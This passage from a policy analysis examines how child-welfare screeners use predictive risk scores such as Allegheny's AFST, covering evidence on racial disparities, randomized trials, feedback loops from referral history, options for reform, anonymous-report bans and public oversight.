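Screeners didn't simply follow the displayed score, though. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have caught some of the mistaken mandatory flags, but they still investigated 57% of the referrals that carried one, compared with 66% of all referrals with the flag.

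The test may overstate how many errors screeners caught. The researchers calculated the "correct" scores later, from records that could have changed by then, for example if someone identified a different perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the screener would appear to have spotted a score that was too low. The researchers think, plausibly, that such changes mattered less than the fault itself, but they don't separate the two effects.

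These screeners had also learned to read a family's record before the tool existed. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), less experienced workers' decisions follow the score more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions without it. As staff turn over, an agency could lose the people best able to notice a wrong score, so results from 2017 may overstate how well screeners today notice one.

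Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the study's three researchers, had earlier published a paper on the AFST with Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the tool's developers (Chouldechova and colleagues).

### Counting the same history twice

A screener who has read a family's record and then sees a high score may treat the score as a second piece of evidence, even though it comes largely from the same record. In an invented example, 10% of referred children are later placed, so the odds are 1 to 9. The screener reads a long history, of a kind that is three times as common among children who are later placed, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The score then comes up high. A score this high is 4.5 times as common among placed children, but a factor of 3 comes from the history the screener has just read, and only 1.5 from records the screener hasn't seen. The correct odds and the double-counted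 odds are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 \times 1.5 = \frac{1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{9} \times 3 \times 4.5 = \frac{3}{2}.$$

The screener's estimate should rise from 25% to 33%, but double counting takes it to 60%.

None of the studies discussed here measures double counting directly. When a score conflicted with their decision, the Colorado teams often made the opposite mistake and dismissed the score entirely, including any information it drew from records they hadn't read. When the score matched their decision, they took it as support. That is double counting if both the decision and the score were based on the family's history, though it may only have made the workers more confident in what they had already decided.

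During the AFST fault, screeners investigated roughly the same share of the referrals that should have carried the mandatory flag, whatever score they saw. This suggests that they relied on the record and the call and gave the score little weight, but the problem with the recalculated scores applies here too.

When the default decision is based on the score, history can be counted twice even if the screener counts it only once. Suppose a screener reads a long record, gives it proper weight and decides to close the referral. If the same record has produced a score of 18, the default is still to investigate.

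An agency could test whether workers count a family's history twice, once from the record and once through the score. It could give workers realistic invented referrals and randomly vary whether they see the record and whether they see the score. The score should change fewer decisions among workers who have read the record. If it changes just as many, they are probably counting the history twice.

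### Workers compared with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if Allegheny had followed V1's scores automatically, investigating every child who scored 15 or more and closing the rest. They found a Black–White gap in screen-in rates of 20 percentage points under this rule, compared with 9 points under the decisions workers actually made. The county then gave them a corrected dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. These are the corrected figures:

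| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, from January 2015 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool, to May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone, with a cut-off of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Automatic decisions would clearly have been more unequal than workers' decisions, but the size of the difference depends partly on the cut-off, because the automatic rule would have investigated about 59% of these children, compared with workers' 47% or so. V1 also displayed the higher of its placement and re-referral scores, so some of the gap may come from the re-referral model, which the county later dropped. The stricter cut-off for mandatory screen-ins used only the placement score. At that cut-off, the gap is smaller in percentage points (11.7) but larger as a ratio (1.56,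 compared with 1.36 at the cut-off of 15).

Workers disagreed with the score in both directions. In the original data, they closed referrals for 22% of all Black children and 18% of all White children who would have been investigated under the rule. They also investigated 13% of Black children and about 19% of White children who would have been screened out under it. Most of the workers who discussed race said they didn't base decisions on it, although five caseworkers considered that people might report Black families too readily. Cheng and colleagues think the racial gap shrank mainly because workers considered each case as a whole and discounted scores that seemed to reflect contact with public agencies.

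A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that workers were correcting the tool's mistakes, since flipping a coin for every referral would produce no gap. The workers' decisions would also have to be at least as accurate as the score, and the evidence is weakest on this point. In the original data the score alone was right more often (51.0% against 46.5%), while in the corrected data the workers were right more often (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Their measure also counts an investigation as right if the child was later placed or soon referred again, and both outcomes can depend on whether the county investigated.

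### Workers with the score compared with workers without it

An agency deciding whether to adopt a tool learns more from comparing workers who have the score with workers who don't. In the corrected Allegheny figures, the gap barely changed after the county introduced the tool, falling from 7.8 points to 7.1.

The county also commissioned an evaluation from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who compared screening trends before and after the launch. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the 2019 results, racial differences in screen-in rates fell, but racial differences in accuracy may have grown. Accuracy improved for children whom the county investigated and may have slipped slightly for those it screened out. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that the gains in accuracy seemed larger for White children. They also note that the evaluation had only 17 months of follow-up and limited power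 to detect effects.

Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, which the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* accepted in May 2026, covers a longer period. It uses 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 and asks whether screen-in rates changed differently for referrals with at least one Black child than for referrals with White children and no Black children:

$$\text{effect on the gap} = (\text{Black}_{\text{after}} - \text{Black}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{White}_{\text{after}} - \text{White}_{\text{before}}).$$

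This measures the tool's effect if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

| Black–White gap, in percentage points | Before the AFST | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all referrals | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Screened in, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| A child removed within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 |
| The same, with CPS referrals as a comparison group | 3.5 | −1.7 |

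The last row is a useful check because the score can't affect screening for CPS referrals. If something else had narrowed racial gaps across the whole agency, it should have narrowed the gap there too. But that row's estimate is the least certain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1.

The annual figures are less encouraging. The overall screening gap fell sharply when the tool arrived and then rebounded, and only among the highest scores did the reduction last. That is roughly where the default to investigate applies, so the default probably had more lasting influence than the number. (The match isn't exact, because the researchers grouped referrals by V3 scores, while screeners had seen earlier versions for most of the period.)

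Stapleton and colleagues estimated the overall effect at 0.7 points in their corrected analysis, while Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated it at 3.3. The estimates may differ because Stapleton and colleagues counted children and started in 2015, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals and started in 2010. The gap changes from year to year, so the choice of "before" period can affect the estimate a lot.

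### Did the smaller gap help children?

A racial gap in removals can narrow because the county removes fewer Black children or more White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues find some evidence that the tool led workers to screen in more White children at high risk of removal. They define a missed case as a screened-out referral in which a child enters foster care within six months. The share of referrals with a missed case fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children, so the relative drop was about twice as large for White children. The smaller gap in removals therefore doesn't prove that the tool kept Black families together.

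The share of referrals that led to an investigation but no placement within six months also fell by about 4% for each group, but it rose among referrals with the highest scores. Those extra investigations may have led to useful services or put families through an inquiry without benefit.

Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool probably improved welfare for both groups. However, they judge decisions mainly by placement, which the AFST also predicts. Their results therefore show that decisions agreed better with later placements, but not necessarily with danger. A screened-out child will usually need a new referral before entering foster care, and that referral is scored too, so the tool could also affect how many missed cases come to light. A second measure, which counts investigations that substantiated nothing, also improved, but it depends on another agency decision.

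Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract to the county, still work with it, and disclose interests in a data analytics company. This doesn't invalidate the results, but an independent team should repeat the analysis and check the choice of starting year in particular.

### A randomized trial with hospital records

*Better Together*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, offers stronger evidence on harm because it combines random assignment with hospital records. In this Colorado trial, which had a sample of 4,681, teams deciding whether to investigate could consult a score for a random set of reported families. They consulted the tool in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

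In the February 2026 version of the paper, access to the score reduced hospitalizations for injury by 21% without changing the overall rate of investigation. A broader index of harm from hospital records fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change. Most of the benefit came from fewer children having outcomes in the worst 1%. Hospital records, as an outside check, have some of the problems described earlier, but random assignment should make those problems similar whether or not workers saw the score.

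The teams got this result by investigating more of the children who were in danger and fewer of those who were healthy, at least according to hospital records. They did not get it by investigating more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills analyzed the teams' notes and suggest that having a summary of the record freed workers to think about the new allegation and how the family's circumstances had changed. If so, the score may be useful partly because workers spend less time reviewing the past records it is based on.

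Without the tool, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after adjustment for underlying risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at rates similar to those for other low-scoring children, with no clear rise in harm. This is encouraging, but the trial could easily have missed an increase in harm to these children, because Black children made up only 4% of the sample, or about 190 cases, and fewer still had low scores. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income halved, but those changes were not statistically significant.

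Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than automatic decisions would have, and find no case for forcing workers to investigate high-scoring children. Rittenhouse and colleagues, by contrast, credit Allegheny's default for much of the reduction in disparities there. Both could be right, because a default may help more where individual screeners differ widely in how they treat Black and White families than where a team of about five discusses each referral. Neither study tests this, and Allegheny has far more Black families in its system.

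Vaithianathan's research center built the tool and supported the trial, part of a research program that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Grimon and Mills registered the experiment in advance, which made it harder to choose the outcomes afterward.

### Other evidence on access to scores

Effects elsewhere have been smaller. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where a technical limitation let teams see scores only in the morning. Access slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some cases to a less intrusive track, but the effects faded. The comparison is not fully secure because the researchers couldn't tell which referrals teams had handled in the morning before the tool launched. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%,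 so the sessions may have differed for reasons other than the scores.

Some agencies use scores after screening. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined 121 counties that used them during investigations and found that confirmed maltreatment fell by around 1%, mainly among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, and later referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

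A model retrained on the Northampton placements would learn partly from the score's influence on those decisions. The placements may still have been right, and the drop in later referrals is some evidence of that. But referrals may also have dropped because children in foster care spend less time with the families that people would otherwise report.

### How an unequal score can make decisions more equal

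A score can be more unequal between groups than workers' decisions are and still make those decisions more equal. In an invented example with 100 children in each group, the score labels 40 high-risk in group A and 20 in group B.

| Who decides | Group A investigated | Group B investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without the score | 70% of high-risk, 30% of others: 46 | 50% of high-risk, 25% of others: 30 | 16 points |
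| Workers with the score | 75% of high-risk, 20% of others: 42 | 75% of high-risk, 20% of others: 31 | 11 points |
| The score alone | All high-risk, no others: 40 | All high-risk, no others: 20 | 20 points |

Without the score, workers treat children in group A more severely than other children at the same level of risk. Seeing the score removes that difference. Workers follow the score only part of the time, so their decisions differ less between the groups than the scores do.

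Once workers treat children with the same risk label equally, the gap depends only on how closely they follow the score. If they investigate a share $h$ of high-risk children and a share $l$ of the others, the gap is

$$(0.40 - 0.20)(h - l).$$

With $h$ at 75% and $l$ at 20%, the gap is 11 points. If the agency then told workers to override the score less often, $h - l$ would grow and the gap would widen again, to as much as 20 points. So evidence that a tool narrowed a gap while workers could override it can't justify making the score binding.

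The example also works only if "high-risk" means the same thing in both groups. If group A has more high-risk children only because more people report its families, workers who treat equal scores equally will still investigate group A too often. The row in Rittenhouse and colleagues' results that compares referrals with the same score has the same problem.

### The part played by referral history

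All of these studies test a complete score, so none can separate the effect of past referrals from that of the other inputs. This matters less for the tool that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, since they report that most of its predictive power comes from the household's child-welfare history. But that history includes placements and findings as well as unproven referrals.

The closest thing to a test comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues, who repeated their analysis using only referrals in which no child had been referred in the previous 12 months. The effects on screening and removal were similar, so families with recently referred children don't explain the main result. But the children and adults could still have older referrals on file, so most of the history inputs could still have affected the scores.

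A trial could isolate the effect of referral history by randomly assigning teams to see scores from one of two models, identical except that one leaves out referral counts. If injuries fell just as much without the counts, the counts would be adding little to children's safety. The agency could also compare racial gaps and the number of investigations between the two groups.

The studies also provide little evidence about what happens over several rounds of referral. Rittenhouse and colleagues follow removals for only three months after a referral in their main analysis. Haim and Vaithianathan track new referrals for almost two years, but their results conflict. In one table, the re-referral rate was 3.2 percentage points lower when workers used the tool, but in another, children were re-referred more often when workers used it (56% against 51%). The tables use different samples, and neither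 comparison adjusts for differences between the families.

The Colorado trial could provide a better answer because it randomized which families' teams had access to a score. The researchers could compare how many families in each group were referred again, what new entries they had on file by then and how high they scored. They would need to include families who were never referred again, since access to the score may affect who returns. If families whose teams had access had more entries and higher scores but no more injuries, that would be direct evidence of a feedback loop.

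## Ways to weaken the loop and what each costs

An agency can change its model's inputs the next time developers refit the model, but changing which records the state keeps usually requires a new law. Few of these changes have been tested directly, so estimates of their drawbacks are partly guesswork.

### Changing what the model counts

The most obvious change is to stop counting screened-out referrals, so that a call that no one investigated no longer raises the next score. But the model would then count only referrals the county had chosen to investigate, so two families with identical calls could get different scores because a screener sent an investigator to only one of them. The model would depend less on who calls and more on the agency's own past decisions, which are more prone to feedback.

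Removing screened-out referrals from the model could also miss children in danger, since children with only screened-out referrals died at a higher rate than unreported children in both California and South Australia. But the evidence that each *further* referral adds danger is poor, so capping the count may be better than removing it. The model would then record only whether there was any screened-out referral in the past year, not how many. In the invented example from earlier, a family with three such referrals would have an 11.9% predicted chance of placement instead of 21.4%, and a hostile caller would gain nothing by calling again.

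Counting unfounded referrals separately is probably better than leaving them out, because a cleared investigation can then lower the score. But training could give the count a positive weight if children in cleared families are still placed more often than average. A developer could forbid a positive weight, though the model would lose some accuracy. Either way, the developer should check whether other inputs, such as V2's flag for having a county ID, take over the weight of whatever was removed.

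Shorter windows let a family's record fade sooner, but they don't correct for unequal reporting. Take again two families in equal danger, one referred 0.2 times a year on average and the other 0.4 times. The chance that each has at least one referral on record is:

| How far back the model looks | First family | Second family | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.8% | 9.4% | 4.6 points | 1.95 |
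| 365 days | 18% | 33% | 15 points | 1.82 |
| 548 days | 26% | 45% | 19 points | 1.74 |
| 10 years | 86% | 98% | 12 points | 1.14 |

A 90-day window marks far fewer families, but the second family is still almost twice as likely to be among them. Short windows also leave out real history. With a one-year window, most of the returning children in Palmer and colleagues' study would have looked new, because the median gap before the next referral was 18 months.

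Undated flags, such as "any prior referral", are the easiest inputs to give up. When the ACLU's auditors removed undated jail, probation and benefits flags, accuracy barely fell. They didn't test removing the referral flag, but V2 also has dated counts that carry much of the same information.

Merging calls about one incident stops three witnesses to the same bruise from counting as three referrals. But it also discards the number of witnesses, and independent witnesses make an allegation more credible, so the model could keep the number of different callers as a separate input. Merging wouldn't help someone like Shavona Warmington, a mother of six in Queens, who alleges that one person reported her every several months for a decade (Hager, 2025, *New York Bans Anonymous Child Welfare Reports*). Calls that far apart wouldn't be merged, and only a count of distinct callers would show that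 they came from one person.

Caseworkers' assessments may not be a good replacement for administrative history. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* trained models on risk questionnaires and case notes to predict whether children would return to their parents. The best questionnaire model identified only 16.7% of the cases in which children did not return, and the best case-note model identified 35.7%. The samples were small, and reunification is a different decision from screening, so this is only weak evidence against using assessments for screening.

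### The case for keeping history

If past referrals are removed from the model, screeners will still read them on their computers. Each screener will weigh them differently, whereas a model gives the same record the same weight whoever is on shift. Removing them from the model could therefore make screening decisions less consistent.

A new Arizona law expands the use of past calls in screening. From January 1, 2027, hotline workers must read the narrative of every call made about a child in the previous 90 days, including calls that didn't qualify as reports. They may use what they learn to decide whether a new allegation qualifies, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1174*, a summary of the law, which the governor has signed. The sponsor, Senator Werner, held hearings after several child deaths and argues that repeated reports "cannot be viewed in isolation", as quoted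 in Arizona Senate Republicans' *After DCS Investigation, Senator Werner Child Safety Reform Clears Legislature*.

This argument supports letting workers see old calls more than it supports having a model count them. Someone who reads four narratives can notice that they repeat one disproved allegation, while V2 would add four to a count. The Arizona law does use one count, but the consequence is milder than a default to investigate. After four reports about the same caregiver in under 12 months, the investigation goes to a specialist with at least two years' experience or, if available, advanced forensic training. That should help whether the reports are true or malicious.

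New York's rule is narrower. When a mandated reporter alleges physical harm, the state hotline flags the report if the family had two other reports within six months that investigators substantiated or are still investigating. The New York State Senate's *S. 8778* (2026) reproduces the provision. Cleared reports don't count toward the flag, although the hotline still sends earlier reports to the local agency.

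### Deleting records and identifying callers

Deleting records earlier removes both the old referral and whatever the investigation added. Pennsylvania now keeps valid general protective services (GPS) referrals for ten years, longer than before. Deletion also destroys the evidence that an investigator cleared a family, so the family could be interviewed again about the same allegation. An agency could avoid this without a new law by keeping the record for investigators but excluding it from the model after a set date.

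Several states have instead tried to stop bad referrals from entering the record. Texas passed a ban on anonymous reports in 2023. Under the Texas Legislature's bill, hotline staff must tell callers who won't identify themselves that they can go to the police instead. New York's governor signed a similar law on December 19, 2025, according to Brisport (2025), in *Family Civil Rights Bill Signed Into Law*. It was due to take effect 180 days later, on June 17, 2026. The state keeps the caller's name confidential. The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment, which PRIA's *New York S 8778* lists as signed, lets the hotline pass on an anonymous report if it reasonably believes the caller is under 18. (Newsday counts New York as the third state with a ban, and NYU Law's *Family Defense Clinic achieves legislative reform of child abuse reporting* as the second. California has also restricted anonymous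 reports, which may explain the difference.)

Supporters of these laws can point to evidence that anonymous reports are substantiated less often. Hager cites federal statistics in which investigators found 96% of anonymous reports baseless, compared with 83% of all reports. An anonymous report is about a quarter as likely to be supported as reports overall (4% against 17%). "Baseless" means that the investigation didn't support the allegation, not that the caller lied.

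It is harder to estimate how many maltreatment cases a ban could miss. In Texas, investigators confirmed about 1,000 of some 12,000 anonymous reports in the year before the ban, according to an advocacy group that opposed it (KETR (2023)). In New York, an advocate quoted by Brisport says that over 10,000 families are investigated each year solely because of anonymous reports and that 93% are cleared, which leaves about 700 families in which the investigation found something. But Hager says just over 4,000 children are investigated, and the national 4% rate would leave about 160 of them. The two counts can't both be right if they measure the same thing.

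The actual loss should be smaller than either figure suggests, because some callers will give their names once they learn that the state keeps them confidential, though others won't. State and city officials warned that some callers have a legitimate fear of identifying themselves (BTPM, 2025), and opponents told Newsday that some abuse would go undetected until a child was injured or killed. Nobody can measure this in New York yet, because the rule is less than six months old.

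A ban also can't stop malicious callers who give their names, but it makes them easier to identify, and an agency could then remove their referrals from the model. *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026) describes Katie Valdez, whose ex-partner pleaded guilty in 2025 to filing false reports. Valdez says caseworkers kept visiting for more than a year although they knew the allegations were false. ACS, the city's child-welfare agency, replies that state law requires it to assess the home after every report, even one it suspects is fake. If so, the agency couldn't have prevented the visits, but it could still keep those reports from raising the family's score.

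### Changing how workers use the score

An agency can keep past referrals in the score but prevent them from triggering an investigation by themselves. It could calculate each score twice, with and without past referrals, and make investigation the default only if both scores reach the cut-off. A screener would then use ordinary judgment for a family that scores 18 with its history and 11 without it. However, Allegheny's default seems to have produced the most lasting reduction in its racial screening gap, and a weaker default could reverse some of that reduction.

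The same two numbers would be useful on the screener's display. The ACLU notes that Allegheny's screeners don't see the values of the inputs behind a score, so they may be guessing when they try to work out why it is high. A display reading "18, or 11 without past referrals" would show screeners how much of the score comes from history they have already read in the file, which should reduce double counting. It is also safer than a list of individual weights, because overlapping windows can make a referral appear to lower the risk. However, some workers may treat the lower number as the true one and dismiss history that matters. An agency should test the display on invented referrals first.

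Agencies could also offer voluntary services instead of an investigation. This avoids a formal finding, and Allegheny describes referrals to services and other lighter support as possible responses to a score. The trials of non-investigative assessments don't suggest that this would reduce later referrals. The bigger worry is that diverted families could lose protection against injuries, which fell after investigations in the threshold study by Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey.

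Accepting services doesn't necessarily remove a family from the feedback loop either. In 2025 New York City extended its severe-harm model to families on its non-investigative track, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation. Since February 2025 the city has run another model on children about 100 days into prevention services. It uses past investigations and time in foster care to predict whether a child will be in a substantiated investigation within two years. Senior staff use the prediction to decide which families' planning meetings need a specialist. An agency that wants services to be a real alternative should not use a family's acceptance of them as a risk input.

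A short visit before the screening decision, called a field screen, is a compromise. In Allegheny, the rules required one for children under seven. Allegheny's developers found that screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children in that group. Among older children, who didn't need a field screen, screeners were more inclined to screen in Black children than White children. The developers suggested that the extra information had reduced the disparity. That is plausible, but the two groups differed in age, which could be part of the explanation.

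### Checking whether the loop is there

An agency can run a second model without referral history with little disruption, because staff never need to see its scores. It can then compare injury rates between children in families whom only the full model ranks as high-risk and children in families whom neither model flags. If the first group is injured no more often, history may be adding investigations without helping to identify children in danger. The comparison is fairest among referrals that the agency screened out, since an investigation may prevent injuries, but those referrals are a selected group too.

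Agencies should separately track families whose referrals were all unfounded. At each referral, the agency can calculate the family's score with and without the entries from earlier unfounded referrals. If the difference grows from one referral to the next, those earlier referrals are raising the score. The agency can then use injury rates to help judge whether the increase is justified.

The agency should also keep making some decisions without the score, so that it can measure what the tool changes. Withholding the score at random from a small share of referrals would produce evidence slowly. Suppose 2% of referred children would have a hospital injury without the tool, and the tool prevents 21% of those injuries, as in the Colorado trial. At about 13,000 GPS referrals a year, and treating each referral as one child, Allegheny would need over seven years to detect that effect reliably if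 it withheld the score from 10% of referrals, and about two and a half years if it withheld it from half.

But if the tool works that well, the half without scores would have about 27 more injured children a year than it would with scores. A 10% group without scores would have about five more. So it is reasonable to keep a small group permanently to check common outcomes, such as screening rates and the gaps between groups. A test for injuries should be large and stop on a fixed date.

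A basic audit needs no experiment:

1. For each referral, count the earlier referrals that were on file that day, using the same rules as the model.
2. Follow screened-in and screened-out referrals for the same length of time, and count only injuries that happen after the referral.
3. Fill in the table below for each group of families, with confidence intervals and a placebo condition such as appendicitis.
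4. Repeat it with earlier referrals divided into screened-out, cleared and substantiated.

These figures are invented:

| Group and earlier referrals | Referrals | Investigated | Substantiated, of those investigated | Placed within two years | Hospital injury within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | 10,000 | 40% | 20% | 5% | 3.0% |
| A, one or two | 6,000 | 48% | 24% | 7% | 4.0% |
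| A, three or more | 3,000 | 60% | 28% | 11% | 6.0% |
| B, none | 8,000 | 42% | 20% | 5% | 3.0% |
| B, one or two | 8,000 | 55% | 17% | 7% | 3.2% |
| B, three or more | 7,000 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 3.4% |

In group A, injuries double as the number of referrals rises, and investigators confirm more of what they look into. Past referrals seem to measure danger there. In group B, the county investigates and places many more of the children with long histories, but their injuries hardly increase and investigators confirm a smaller share of the allegations. A model that gives referrals the same weight in both groups would overstate the danger to children in group B. Placement alone would have hidden this, because it rises almost equally in both. (Investigations could also be preventing injuries in group B, which the agency could check by comparing families just above and just below its cut-off.)

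### Contesting a record or a score

A family can do little about a score when the county produces it, because that happens within hours of the call and the county may decide whether to investigate before the family knows anyone has called. According to research the ACLU cites, many families in Allegheny may not know the tool exists, and those who do have no clear way to raise concerns about it. The auditors also point out that a parent can't change a permanent flag.

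Correcting the underlying record would help more, because a correction affects every later score. But V2 also counts screened-out referrals, which nobody has checked and which contain no finding for families to appeal.

An agency could let parents ask for their referral history, dispute mistaken identities and duplicate entries, and have referrals removed from the model when a court finds that the caller lied. Allegheny stores the inputs each time the tool runs, so it could also recalculate past scores to check whether an error had changed a decision. The main danger is that telling a parent about a referral could expose the caller or lead the parent to pressure the child, so the agency would need to be able to withhold details, and sometimes the referral itself.

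### The 2017 ethical analysis and the county's reply

Before launching the AFST, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services commissioned an ethical analysis from Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. They judged the tool ethically appropriate, subject to recommendations on training, monitoring and effective services. They argued mainly that the county should judge the tool against current practice rather than perfection, because screeners already make mistakes and work with racially unequal data.

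Dare and Gambrill accepted that a family's history with the agency could lead the AFST "to overstate the actual risk status of a child or family". But they thought this feedback problem was less serious than in policing, where past stops of young Black men can be used to justify more stops. A high AFST score leads to a home visit meant to find out the family's real level of risk and to help.

This answer works only if the investigator's findings enter the record the model uses. In V2 they often don't, since a visit that clears the family can't lower its next score. The argument also assumes that an investigation does a safe family little harm, which parents like Valdez and Warmington would dispute.

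The county agreed with the overall conclusion. It promised outside evaluations, three hours of staff training before launch and a review of the model within a year. It also wrote that the score should never override workers' judgment, although the tool launched with a "mandatory" screen-in rule that only a supervisor could override. The county did less than the ethicists asked about protocols for using information on people who were not the main concern of a call. It answered that consent and privacy weren't relevant concerns, because screeners could already see the data. But letting screeners look up another adult's old referral is different from automatically counting it toward a child's score.

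### What authorities have done

Oregon stopped using its screening algorithm in 2022 over concerns about racial disparities. The Associated Press reported at the time that the state would instead use Structured Decision Making, a tool that includes items on prior investigations. Dropping a predictive model therefore doesn't necessarily remove a family's history from the decision. A 2025 StateScoop report suggests that an Oregon agency has since returned to predictive models, but it is unclear whether any has.

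The Associated Press also reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the AFST discriminates against families with disabilities. It is unclear whether that inquiry is still open. The county still uses the tool, and its current web page describes the tool's evaluations and ethical review but doesn't mention the inquiry.

New York City is expanding its use of such models. ACS reported six algorithmic tools for 2025, including the severe-harm model, which runs daily. The agency withholds that model's scores from investigators and quality reviewers, so a high score can't directly influence what they write in the file. A high score can still lead to extra review, and reviewers who find gaps in an investigation ask the field office to fix them, which may add entries to the file.

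ACS argues that its algorithms don't need public oversight because they only decide which cases staff review first, according to Defector. They do differ from a tool that affects whether to investigate at all, but families still have an interest in knowing what singles them out. The same article reports that an internal ACS audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributes partly to real differences and partly to bias. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the state comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out his office's 2023 recommendations on government use of AI.
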